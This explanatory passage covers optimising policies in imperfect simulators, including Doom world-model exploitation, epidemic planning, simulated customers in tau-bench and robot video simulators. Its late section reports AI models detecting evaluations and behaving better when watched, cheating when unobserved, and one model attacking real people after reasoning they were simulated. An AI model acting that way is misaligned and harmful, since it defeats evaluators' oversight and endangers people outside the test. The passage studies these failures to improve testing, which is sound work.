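Janko and colleagues compared the plans from their genetic algorithm with the measures that governments had taken during 50 periods of 60 days in various territories. The evolved plans did better in all 50 cases when the model estimated infections for both, and in 47 when the researchers used reported infections for the real measures. On average, the algorithm could find a plan with the same number of infections at 47 per cent lower cost, or with 69 per cent fewer infections at the same cost.

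Even in the second comparison, only the infections under the real policies are actual outcomes. The infections under the evolved plans are forecasts from the same model that the algorithm used to select those plans, and the costs on both sides are estimates from the literature and expert opinion. The comparison therefore shows that the model predicts large improvements over real policies, but not how much of that improvement would occur in practice.

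*A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications Across Epidemiological Stages* found 92 publications on developing and optimising interventions in human populations, 85 of them mainly about COVID-19. Reinforcement learning was the most common method, with 37 publications. EpiWorld, the 2026 system with a learned world model, also scored policies in a second model, which RHEA did not do.

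## Policies that exploit learned world models

The researchers who optimised restrictions against a COVID-19 predictor could not test the winning policies in a real country. The equivalent test is easy with a video game, because a program can train a policy in a learned model of the game and then run that policy in the actual game. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) did this in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* and found an early case of model exploitation, in which a policy's score in a model improves through the model's errors, without a matching gain in the target system.

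### Monsters that never fired

The game was a level of Doom in which monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs and the player can only dodge left or right. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The level counts as solved when the average score over 100 games is above 750.

The researchers recorded 10,000 games played with random moves. One neural network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers. A second network, the world model, learned to use the current numbers, the player's move and its memory of earlier steps to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player dies. A small controller with 1,088 adjustable numbers chose the moves. An evolution strategy adjusted these numbers without playing the actual game, testing 64 candidates per generation on 16 games each, all simulated by the world model.

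In early experiments, the search produced a controller whose movements kept the monsters from ever firing in some simulated games. If a fireball began to form, the controller's movements made it vanish. Moving has no such effect in the actual game.

Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why their controller could exploit the world model. Its movements led to situations that were rare in the recorded games, so the world model had little data on them. The controller also had access to the world model's internal memory, so evolution could find movements that pushed this memory into a state without fireballs. The lockdown policy that Zhang and colleagues trained in Covasim had a milder form of this access, because it received counts of exposed people that no health department has.

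### Making the model less predictable

The world model gives a probability distribution over possible next images, and the program draws one at random from it. The temperature, τ, controls how random the draw is. At τ = 1 the program uses the probabilities the model learned. Lower temperatures favour the most likely image, and higher ones make unlikely images more common.

Suppose the model gives a monster a 10 per cent chance of firing. Sampling at temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. The chance of firing becomes 13 per cent at τ = 1.15, 1.2 per cent at τ = 0.5, and about one in 3.5 billion at τ = 0.1.

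The researchers trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them over 100 actual games. Higher scores are better, so the shortfall is the score in the model minus the score in the game.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the game | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
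| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

Random moves scored 210 in the game, so the two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model did no better than chance in the game. At τ = 0.1 the model's monsters never fire, whatever the player does, so almost any controller gets a nearly perfect score and the search has no basis for choosing between them. This failure of the model raises scores without any exploitation by the policy, whereas the vanishing fireballs depended on how the controller moved.

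At τ = 1.15 the model was harder than the game, and its controller did best. At τ = 1.30 the gap between model and game was smallest, but the controller survived 339 fewer steps. Similarly, in robot experiments by Jakobi and colleagues, some noise in the simulator helped but too much did harm.

Finding the right temperature required testing in the actual game. A researcher who saw only the scores in the model would have chosen τ = 0.1, which performed worst of the five in the actual game. Epidemic planners also see only simulated scores when they set the amount of randomness in a simulator.

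Random play covered this simple game well enough to train a usable model. For harder tasks, *World Models* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, proposes running the controller in the real environment, adding the new data to the training set, retraining both networks and repeating. The ESP method for COVID-19 restrictions uses the same loop.

### Why some reversals are unavoidable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether a model can be wrong without reversing the order of any two policies. It uses the standard framework of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, T, for the next state. A policy π gives the probability of taking each action in each state. Its value, J_T(π), is its average total reward, with later rewards counting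 for less.

Take T as the model and T′ as the real environment. The two are exploitable if the policies under consideration include a pair, π and π′, for which

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

This is a ranking reversal, with rewards in place of losses. The paper proves that a reversal must exist whenever the set of policies contains an open subset, meaning a policy together with all the policies whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. The exceptions are when the model and the environment rank all the policies identically, or when either gives every policy the same value, as the Doom model almost did at τ = 0.1.

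An example with two adjustable probabilities shows the main idea of the proof. Suppose that reward in the model rises at a rate of 1 as either probability increases, while reward in the environment rises at a rate of 2 with the first and 1 with the second. Raising the first by 0.02 and lowering the second by 0.03 then reduces reward by 0.01 in the model but increases it by 0.01 in the environment, so the old and new policies form a reversal. A step like this exists wherever the model and the environment have different directions of steepest improvement. The harder part of the proof shows that if these directions agree throughout an open subset, the model and the environment rank all policies identically.

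The theorem also covers the set of all policies whose value is within some fixed distance of the best, so considering only good policies does not avoid the problem. But reversals matter less within this set. If two policies are both within 1 point of the best in the real environment, choosing the worse one lowers the value by at most 1 point.

### Short lists and lotteries

The theorem does not cover finite lists of options, which may or may not contain a reversal. In the invented example with allocations X, Y and Z, the model's forecasts are wrong for both populations A and B, but only A contains a reversal.

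A more general guarantee for finite lists of policies exists when the error is in the reward rather than the transition probabilities. For almost any finite list, there is a second reward function that ranks the policies differently from the first, for example by treating two of them as equal, but never reverses a pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that changing the transition probabilities cannot always achieve the same result. In its counterexample, one policy earns a reward at every step, another never earns one, and a third earns some, whatever the transition probabilities are. Every model ranks these three correctly, so none gives a different but safe ranking. The example is harmless in itself, but it rules out a general guarantee, and the paper leaves open what conditions on a finite list would provide one.

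Population B also shows that a reversal doesn't necessarily make an optimiser pick the wrong option. Suppose the planner could choose by lottery, with a 55 per cent chance of X (which loses 10 in the model and 16 in reality) and a 45 per cent chance of Z (which loses 15 and 22). The lottery's expected loss is 12.25 in the model and 18.7 in reality. Allocation Y loses 12 in the model and 19 in reality, so the model wrongly ranks Y above the lottery. An optimiser would still choose X, which has the lowest loss in both the model and reality, so the regret would be zero.

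### How far ahead a model is safe

The paper also considers a weaker requirement that ignores small reversals. A reversal exceeds a tolerance ε if one policy is better by more than ε in the model and worse by more than ε in the environment. Let each reward lie between 0 and 1. Let δ be the model error, defined as the largest difference, for any state and action, between the probabilities that the model and the environment give to the same set of next states. No reversal can then exceed ε if the planning horizon is no longer than

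H(ε, δ) = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

For a tolerance of 1 this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 gives 101.

These are effective horizons, and planning continues beyond them. If each step's reward counts for γ times as much as the one before, the horizon is 1/(1 − γ). A horizon of 11 steps corresponds to a γ of about 0.91, and a reward 11 steps away still counts for 35 per cent of its full value. The horizon is also the largest total reward a policy can earn, so a tolerance of 1 is 9 per cent of the maximum for a horizon of 11 but only 1 per cent for a horizon of 101. If the tolerance stayed at 9 per cent of the maximum, an error of 0.001 would be small enough for the longer horizon.

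The formula follows from a known limit on how much a policy's value can differ between two models. For a horizon h, the limit is

h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

With h = 11 and δ = 0.01 this is 11 − 10 = 1. A reversal of more than 1 in both directions would require the two policies' errors to add up to more than 2, so at least one error would have to exceed 1.

An error can reach this limit. Suppose a player earns one point for every step survived. In the model, moving left is safe and moving right has a 1 per cent chance per step of ending the game. In the actual game, these risks are reversed. At a horizon of 11, always moving left earns 11 points in the model but 10 in the game, so the optimiser chooses the wrong direction and loses 1 point. At a horizon of 101, the same error loses 50.5 points, half of the maximum. Most models will do better than this worst case.

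### Why vaccine allocation is only an analogy

A planner with 300 doses makes a single choice from a finite list of allocations, so the set of policies contains no open subset. It would contain one if the planner could choose lotteries between allocations, but no health department would consider those. Treating each group's coverage as a continuous number also creates nearby alternatives, but it makes the number of actions infinite, and the theorem assumes a finite number. Lockdown policies that respond to the epidemic every week are closer to the theorem's setting, except that the authorities observe only part of the epidemic. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* leaves continuous and partly observed problems to future work.

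The argument about slopes carries over informally. If a simulator misjudges how much a dose achieves in one group relative to others, some small transfer of doses between groups will usually help in the simulator but do harm in reality. Whether this changes the winning allocation depends on its winning margin.

The safe horizon is much less useful for an epidemic. Suppose 100,000 susceptible people each have a 1 per cent chance of infection today in the simulator and a 1.1 per cent chance in reality. The expected number of new infections is 1,000 in the simulator and 1,100 in reality, each with a standard deviation of about 32. The two distributions hardly overlap, so δ is about 0.88, and with a tolerance of 1 the safe horizon is two days. Many planners would be happy with a forecast that was wrong by 10 per cent, and it might well rank their options correctly. The safe horizon is still this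 short because it is calculated for the worst possible use of the error.

### Short forecasts and penalties for uncertainty

Small errors compound over a long forecast, as they would over the ESP predictor's 180 days. An early defence was to start each simulated run from a recorded real state and predict only a few steps. This works better for a robot grasping a cup in the next second than for a vaccine programme whose benefits appear over months.

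Another defence uses an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same problem. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are thin, so the spread gives a rough measure of uncertainty. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes how earlier methods for learning from a fixed dataset used such measures. MOPO (2020) subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward when the models' predictions differ. MOReL (2020) stops a simulated run when uncertainty passes a threshold. COMBO (2021) lowers the estimated value of actions outside the data, without explicitly measuring uncertainty.

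In an invented example, three predictors forecast infections under two ways of restricting workplaces. For steady closure they forecast 980, 1,000 and 1,020, an average of 1,000 with a standard deviation of 20. For alternating weeks they forecast 600, 900 and 1,200, an average of 900 with a standard deviation of 300. A program that compares only the averages chooses alternating weeks. If it adds one standard deviation to each average, the scores become 1,020 for steady closure and 1,200 for alternating weeks, so it chooses steady closure. This protects the planner if the forecast for alternating weeks is far too low, but leads to 100 more infections if both averages are correct.

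Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, provide evidence that penalising uncertainty can reduce performance. They added an uncertainty penalty to TD-MPC2, an existing method that plans with a learned world model, and tested it on 24 simulated robot tasks. Average performance fell in all three groups of tasks. The largest drop, from 5,037 to 399, was on a task where a humanoid robot had to reach a point with its left hand. One possible reason is that the penalty multiplies the ensemble's disagreement by its average predicted reward, so it grows very large on tasks with high scores. The penalty had mixed effects on BMPC, a method that trains a stronger policy.

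### Retraining the model on the new policy

A world model that was accurate for the original policy can become inaccurate as the policy improves, because the new policy leads to situations that weren't in its training data. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in robot arms that follow written instructions. Its world model generates video of what the camera would show after each action, and a classifier judges from the video whether the robot has succeeded. Sometimes the video shows a successful grasp where the real gripper would miss, and training then rewards the policy for actions that would fail.

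WoVR retrains the world model once, partway through, on new runs of the improved policy. It also starts some simulated runs shortly before the point where the original policy tends to fail, so the model has fewer steps to predict before that point.

The researchers first tested WoVR on LIBERO, a set of robot tasks whose conventional coded simulator stood in for the real system. The starting policies had learned from one demonstration per task and succeeded 40.5 per cent of the time. Each method could then use 2,500 runs in LIBERO per group of tasks. Training directly on those runs raised the success rate to 44.6 per cent. WMPO, an earlier method that also trains in a world model, reached 50.9 per cent, and WoVR reached 69.5 per cent.

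Before the retraining, the success rate in the world model kept rising as the search continued, and its lead over the rate in LIBERO grew. Afterwards, the two rates moved closer together. A comparison on two of the four groups of tasks held the total at 2,500 runs, to separate the benefit of new runs from that of more data. When the original policy produced all of them, WoVR succeeded 77.5 per cent of the time. Replacing 1,000 with runs by the improved policy raised this to 82.5 per cent. Without the late starting points, it was 79.7 per cent. Both defences helped, but removing either one left most of the improvement over the starting policies' 50 per cent.

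They also tested the trained policies on two real robot arms, with 90 trials per method on each.

| Success rate | Franka arm | Piper arm |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 51.1% | 15.5% |
| WMPO | 64.5% | 18.9% |
| WoVR | 80.0% | 28.9% |

These are measurements in the real target system. The improvement over the starting policy is too large to be chance on the Franka arm, and probably on the Piper too. WoVR's lead over WMPO on the Piper, nine successes out of 90, could still be luck. WoVR also uses a better video model than WMPO, so its lead does not measure the effect of the two defences alone.

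### Repairing the model with human judgement

Collecting new runs can be expensive or dangerous. Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose instead asking people which of two simulated events is more realistic. In a maze, for example, the model might let a player walk through a wall. A person asked which player did better might prefer the one who took this shortcut, and that answer would reinforce the model's error. The same person would reject the shortcut if asked which event is more realistic.

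RENEW trains three models, and most of its questions are about situations where they disagree. The researchers started with maze models, each trained on 500 recorded moves, then used 1,600 comparisons to correct them. The table shows the share of moves whose results the models predicted correctly.

| Size of maze | Before | Questions chosen at random | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
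| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

In a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 comparisons chosen at random made the model slightly worse, while RENEW improved it. A program that knew the true rules answered all the questions, so the tests do not show how well the method copes with human mistakes. The researchers also measured how accurately the models predicted, but did not train policies in the repaired models. In the largest maze, about 5 per cent of moves were still wrong, and a single wrongly predicted passage through a wall can create a false shortcut.

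It is unclear how this would work for epidemics. Almost everyone knows that walls are solid, but few people could say which of two simulated epidemics responds more realistically to closing schools every other week.

### A test that found little exploitation

Optimising a policy in a learned model does not always lead to a large shortfall. Spieler and Behnke checked whether Dream-MPC exploited its learned model in Acrobot Swingup, a simulated task in which a motor must swing a two-part pendulum upright. Dream-MPC starts from a few action sequences generated by a policy and adjusts them to increase the predicted reward. It carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again. The difference between predicted and actual reward was small over three training runs with ten test episodes each.

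Spieler and Behnke suggest that the forecasts were short enough to stay accurate and that replanning at every step corrected some of the errors. The version they tested had no penalty for uncertainty, so such a penalty cannot explain the result. Vaccination planners can replan between deliveries, but they cannot take back doses already given.

Regret can be large even when the shortfall is small. This version of Dream-MPC made accurate forecasts, but much better policies were available: on the pendulum task with camera images, it averaged 147, while BMPC scored about 290.

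### Learned and hand-built simulators

*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists accumulating prediction errors and transfer from simulation to reality among the persistent challenges. Agent-based models share both problems, but their errors arise differently, which affects how a planner could detect them.

A learned model is least reliable where data are thin, and an ensemble can often reveal this because separately trained networks fill the gaps differently. Running several copies of a hand-built simulator does not provide this warning. Five copies of FluTE with different random seeds will produce five different epidemics, but all use the same rule for whom pupils meet when schools close. Calibrating each copy to a different sample of data would vary the parameters but not that rule. If the rule is wrong, all five copies will contain the same error.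 A coding fault can also cause errors where data are plentiful.

Members of an ensemble can also agree on a wrong prediction. By design, the ESP predictor cannot predict that stricter measures do harm, so an ensemble of such predictors would agree that they are harmless even where they are not. Its members might disagree about alternating workplace closures, which were rare in the training data, but they might also make the same error.

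Hand-built simulators also have advantages over learned models. A modeller who knows from a clinical trial that a vaccine reduces susceptibility by 40 per cent can simulate a vaccination campaign before anyone outside the trial has had a dose. A network trained only on unvaccinated populations provides no basis for predicting the effect. People can also read a simulator's rules and find a fault such as the negative vaccine doses in the invented town, whereas the error behind the vanishing fireballs was spread across a network with about 1.7 million parameters.

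For hand-built simulators, the closest equivalent to an ensemble is a set of models from separate teams, such as the 17 COVID-19 models that Shea and colleagues compared. A genetic algorithm could penalise allocations for which the models' predictions differ, as MOPO penalises uncertain actions, but it would then have to run 17 simulators instead of one to score each candidate.

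## Simulated users and test environments for AI agents

Ha and Schmidhuber could check their controllers in the actual game as often as they liked. AI agents are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, and checking them is harder when the task involves people, because recruiting real customers is slow and expensive. Developers therefore often test an agent on customers played by a second language model.

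### How τ-bench works

τ-bench, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a widely used benchmark of this kind, with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In each task, the model that plays the customer receives a written instruction, for example to return an air purifier. The agent does not see this instruction. It has the company's policies and a set of tools for looking up and changing records in a database, and it has to find out what the customer wants by exchanging messages.

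When the conversation ends, a program scores the task 1 for success or 0 for failure. As Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lost in Simulation*, the agent succeeds only if the final database is identical to the one correct result and the agent's messages contain all the information the customer had to receive. An agent's success rate is its average score over the tasks.

A developer who tests several versions of an agent on simulated customers and keeps the one with the highest success rate is like a planner who picks an allocation in a simulator. The success rate with simulated customers corresponds to J_M, and the success rate with real customers to J_R. As with the Doom scores, the shortfall is the simulated rate minus the real one.

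Suppose simulated customers volunteer their order number in 90 per cent of conversations and real customers in 40 per cent. Agent A always asks for the number and succeeds 70 per cent of the time with both groups. Agent B never asks. It succeeds 80 per cent of the time when the customer volunteers the number and 20 per cent otherwise, which gives 74 per cent in the simulation and 44 per cent with real customers. The developer picks B because it scores higher in the simulation. The shortfall is 30 points, the difference between B's simulated and real success rates, and the regret is 26 points, the difference between A's and B's success rates with real customers.

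Training an agent on the score repeats the same selection many times. *UserProxyBench* (2026) cites a method that puts a simulated customer inside the reinforcement-learning loop, and describes a simulated telecom customer who volunteers a name at the start. An agent trained with such customers does not need to learn to ask who they are. The score does not reveal the problem because the final database is still correct. An agent can also learn to exploit the simulated customer, just as the search for faster graphics kernels exploited faults in the scoring program.

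### The same tasks with 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 adults in the United States to read the instructions and play the customers in all 165 tasks. Three separate groups each covered every task once. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, so any difference in its results came from the customers or from chance.

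In the air purifier task, the person gave only a name and postcode when the agent asked for them, could not say which order it was, and took eight turns. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played the same customer in polite full sentences and finished in three turns. Across all tasks, 29 per cent of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1 per cent of GPT-4o's. Words such as "please" and "thanks" appeared in 49 per cent of GPT-4o's messages and 15 per cent of people's. The simulated customers also tended to give more details early on. They made fewer accusations and suggested another approach more often, although the researchers counted such phrases throughout the conversation, not just after the agent made a mistake.

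The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 per cent with the most favourable one. A developer who relied on that simulator would overestimate the agent's success rate with people by 14.2 percentage points.

Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human conversation produced lower success rates than human users did. Zhou and colleagues think these models had trouble following the complicated instructions, and do not consider them more realistic. A simulator could therefore match the human success rate by being too helpful in some conversations and too confused in others, and these errors might cancel out for one agent but not for another.

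To compare simulators with people more broadly, the researchers built an index from 0 to 100, the average of six parts. Four parts compare how often people and simulators do certain things. If a habit has a rate of M in the simulator and H among people, its score is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

Polite words score 48, with rates of 49.0 and 15.3 per cent. The fifth part compares simulators' ratings of the agent with people's ratings. The sixth measures the gap between the agent's success rates with people and with the simulator, averaged over five bands of task difficulty. The table compares the scores of the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, with those the three groups of people got when the researchers compared the groups with one another.

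| Part of the index | People | Best simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Style of communication | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Amount and timing of information | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Questions and uncertainty | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Style accounts for 42 per cent of the difference between the scores of 92.7 and 76.0, while the agent's success rate accounts for only 4 per cent. A simulator could therefore gain many points by writing more curtly, without getting better at predicting whether an agent will succeed. On success rates, the best simulator was almost as close to people as one group of people was to another.

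Prompting a simulator to behave more like a person did not solve the problem. On 50 of the tasks, Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, ask questions and show frustration when the agent made mistakes. Its share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the 11 per cent for people. But its share of messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for people, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The average gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points.

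The participants were playing customers, with no money at stake and no broken air purifier at home, so real customers may be less patient or more persistent. The researchers also discarded conversations in which a language model judged the role-play or survey answers to be poor. This may have removed some of the confused or careless behaviour that a real shop deals with. In a check on 51 conversations, the model rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted.

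People talked to only one agent in the study, so it measures a shortfall but does not test for a ranking reversal. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the order of five simulators on the index stayed largely the same. But no people talked to that agent, so the result doesn't show whether people and simulators would agree on which of the two agents is better.

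### The score and the customer's opinion

Even with a perfect simulated customer, someone would still have to decide what the program should count as success. After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked the participants whether the agent had completed the task. The participants judged 70.6 per cent of the conversations that scored 0 to be successful, and 33 per cent of those that scored 1 to be failures or only partial successes.

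Neither measure is right about every conversation. The program accepts only one final database, so it rejects other solutions that would have satisfied the customer, and known faults in some τ-bench tasks cause other errors. The participants could not check the database against a correct answer, so they might be pleased with an agent that politely confirmed the wrong refund. Some of the disagreement also comes from refusals, because an agent that correctly refuses a request can score 1 while the customer leaves without a refund.

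A developer who selects agents by the program's score may therefore fail to find the one customers prefer, even if every test customer is a real person. The mistake is choosing the wrong loss function, like minimising infections when the aim is to minimise deaths.

### Which simulator, and which people

Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed the model that played the customer. On the 115 shop tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two equally good agents could therefore appear about nine percentage points apart if their developers used different simulated customers. Testing both agents with the same simulator removes this problem, but the simulator's errors may still affect one agent more than the other.

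The researchers also had people act as the customer in 18 of the shop tasks. To choose these, they ran every task five times with a simulated customer and picked three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from none out of five to all five. The agent's average success rate with the simulated customer was therefore 50 per cent on the chosen tasks. With participants in the United States it was 45.2 per cent, only about 5 points lower. The gap was much larger when measured separately at each of the six success rates, averaging 15.1 points.

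| Success with simulated customers | Success with people in the United States |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30.8% |
| 60% | 39.0% |

A difference of 60 points in the simulation shrank to about 8 points with people. Some of this shrinkage is the same selection effect as the optimizer's curse. The researchers chose as the hardest tasks those the agent had failed in all five runs, and some of those failures were probably bad luck. A task with a true success rate of 20 per cent fails five times in a row about a third of the time. Rerunning the chosen tasks with simulated customers would have shown how much of the gap remained. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging each task's difficulty over all their simulators.

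The simulators also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent, though only 22 participants in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. The simulated success rates were off by an average of 11.7 points for Standard American English and 20.3 for African American Vernacular English. Differences between young adults in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States were smaller and not statistically significant.

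A developer who tests only with simulated customers could therefore miss a change that makes the agent worse for one group. An epidemic planner could make a similar mistake if the simulator left out care workers' contacts. Seshadri and colleagues did not compare agents either, so they cannot show how often this leads a developer to choose the wrong one.

### Wrong forecasts and right rankings in robotics

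Robotics researchers have compared many policies both in simulation and on real machines, so their results can separate a bad forecast from a bad ranking. They commonly report two measures. Pearson's correlation, r, is 1 when the simulated scores lie on a rising straight line against the real ones, even if every simulated score is far too low. The mean maximum rank violation, MMRV, measures how much the reversals matter. For each policy, it takes the reversals that involve that policy and finds the largest real difference between the two policies. It then averages these figures over all the policies:

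MMRV = (1/n) Σ_i max_j |R_i − R_j| × [1 if the simulator reverses i and j, otherwise 0]

Here R_i is the real success rate of policy i, and n is the number of policies. An invented example with three policies shows why neither measure can replace the other quantities.

| | Real success | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Policy Q | 50% | 30% | 55% |
| Policy R | 30% | 10% | 30% |
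| Average absolute error | | 20 points | 4.3 points |
| Pearson's r | | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.07 |
| Regret | | 0 | 10 points |

The best policy ranks first in Simulator 1, even though its forecasts are much worse than Simulator 2's. Simulator 2 has a correlation of 0.90, but the wrong policy ranks first in it. Regret cannot exceed n/2 times the MMRV, where n is the number of policies. With eight policies, an MMRV of only 0.05 therefore allows a regret of up to 20 points.

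Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, tested eight policies for a two-armed robot. For the simulator, they trained Google's video generator Veo 2 further on robot data. It takes the current camera images and the robot's planned movements and generates video of what the four cameras would show next. The policy reacts to this video as it would to real images, and after eight seconds a person judges whether the task has succeeded. The researchers compared the results with more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

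In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the policies accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real ones. Population B in the first invented example is similar, except that the forecasts there were too optimistic. One possible reason for the low predictions is that the generated video sometimes contains physical errors. In one clip, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

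The researchers also changed the scenes by adding a coloured cloth, small or large soft toys, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. For the best policy, the simulator correctly ranked these changes by how much they reduced performance, with a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. The predicted success rates were again too low. All the policies did badly with unfamiliar objects, which made the policies harder to tell apart.

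In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built simulators from short videos of real rooms and conventional physics software. They compared several robot policies in six rooms, with 20 real trials per policy in each room. The correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.9 and was 0.81 in the worst room. The simulated scores also correlated at 0.98 with scores from RoboArena, a large benchmark on real robots.

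These correlations are less precise than they look. The paper names four policies, and with only four, unrelated scores would reach a correlation of 0.81 about one time in ten. High correlations in all six rooms are better evidence than a single one, though the same policies appear in each room. An average over 20 real trials can also have a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, which makes the real scores too imprecise to reliably rank policies that score similarly.

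Jain and colleagues also found simulators that ranked policies inaccurately. On Libero, a popular set of simulated tasks, nearly all the policies scored between 90 and 95 per cent, although their performance on real robots ranged from poor to good. Ctrl-World, an openly available video model, had an MMRV of 0.22 and often generated unrealistic video when the robot touched an object. Veo's success therefore does not extend to every video simulator.

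PolaRiS ranked the policies accurately only after the researchers had briefly trained them on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other rooms. This training helped the policies handle small visual differences, such as missing shadows, but too much of it lowered the correlation again.

In both studies, the policies had learned mainly from real robot data and had not been optimised to score well in the simulator under test. The good rankings therefore apply to policies that had little opportunity to exploit the simulator's errors, unlike those that Jiang and colleagues trained inside a learned world model.

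### When a model recognises the test

An AI agent can behave differently in a test if some artefact of the test environment reveals that it is being tested, whereas a simulated person in FluTE cannot react to the epidemic being simulated. A model that follows the rules only when it detects such an artefact will score well on the test and behave badly afterwards.

Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

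The 96 per cent figure is how often the model considered whether it was being tested in that test. It does not show how often the model concluded that it was, whether that changed its behaviour, or how often it has the same suspicion in ordinary use. The last point matters if an agent's behaviour depends on what it suspects. In an invented example, agent P breaks a rule in 10 per cent of tasks whatever it suspects, while agent Q breaks it in 2 per cent of tasks when it suspects a test and 30 per cent when it doesn't.

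| | Share of tasks in which Q suspects a test | Q breaks the rule | P breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the test | 96% | 3% | 10% |
| In use, if suspicion is rare | 5% | 29% | 10% |
| In use, if suspicion is as common as in the test | 96% | 3% | 10% |

The test favours Q, which is the right choice if suspicion is as common in real use as in the test, but a serious mistake if suspicion is rare there.

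Measuring the effect requires changing what the model believes, or comparing tests with real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, did both at OpenAI, using long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models handled these situations worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving it in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the purpose. For example, an agent that thinks a test measures persistence might push past a warning that it would normally obey.

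peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a change in the more worrying direction. The test offered the model a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line about a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The post calls the work very tentative, and these figures come from a single artificial environment. They do not necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's result, because the added line also hints at what the test is for.

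Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2 combine the model's recognition of a test with its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that 43 per cent of the transcripts from one set of safety tests received a high score for awareness, meaning that signals inside the model link the awareness to a specific choice. The post argues that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it changed for better or worse. A developer needs such an estimate to correct the test results.

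A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected with the evaluation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, with invalid arguments, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that the situation is simulated.

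## Testing an allocation before it is used

A planner can check the winning allocation for most known kinds of failure before anyone receives a dose, starting with checks that need only computing time.

| Test, in order | Failures it can detect | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the finalists with new random seeds | Scores that owed much to luck | Every error in the simulator |
| Score the finalists in other models | Errors and artefacts found in only one model | Errors that all the models share |
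| Search for parameter changes that reverse the result | Winners that depend on exact parameter values or punctual delivery | Processes that the model leaves out |
| Forecast a past period in which the measures changed | Wrong predictions about measures people have used | Wrong predictions about untried measures |
| Introduce the plan in randomly chosen places first | Worse real results than a rival plan | Small differences, and better plans outside the trial |
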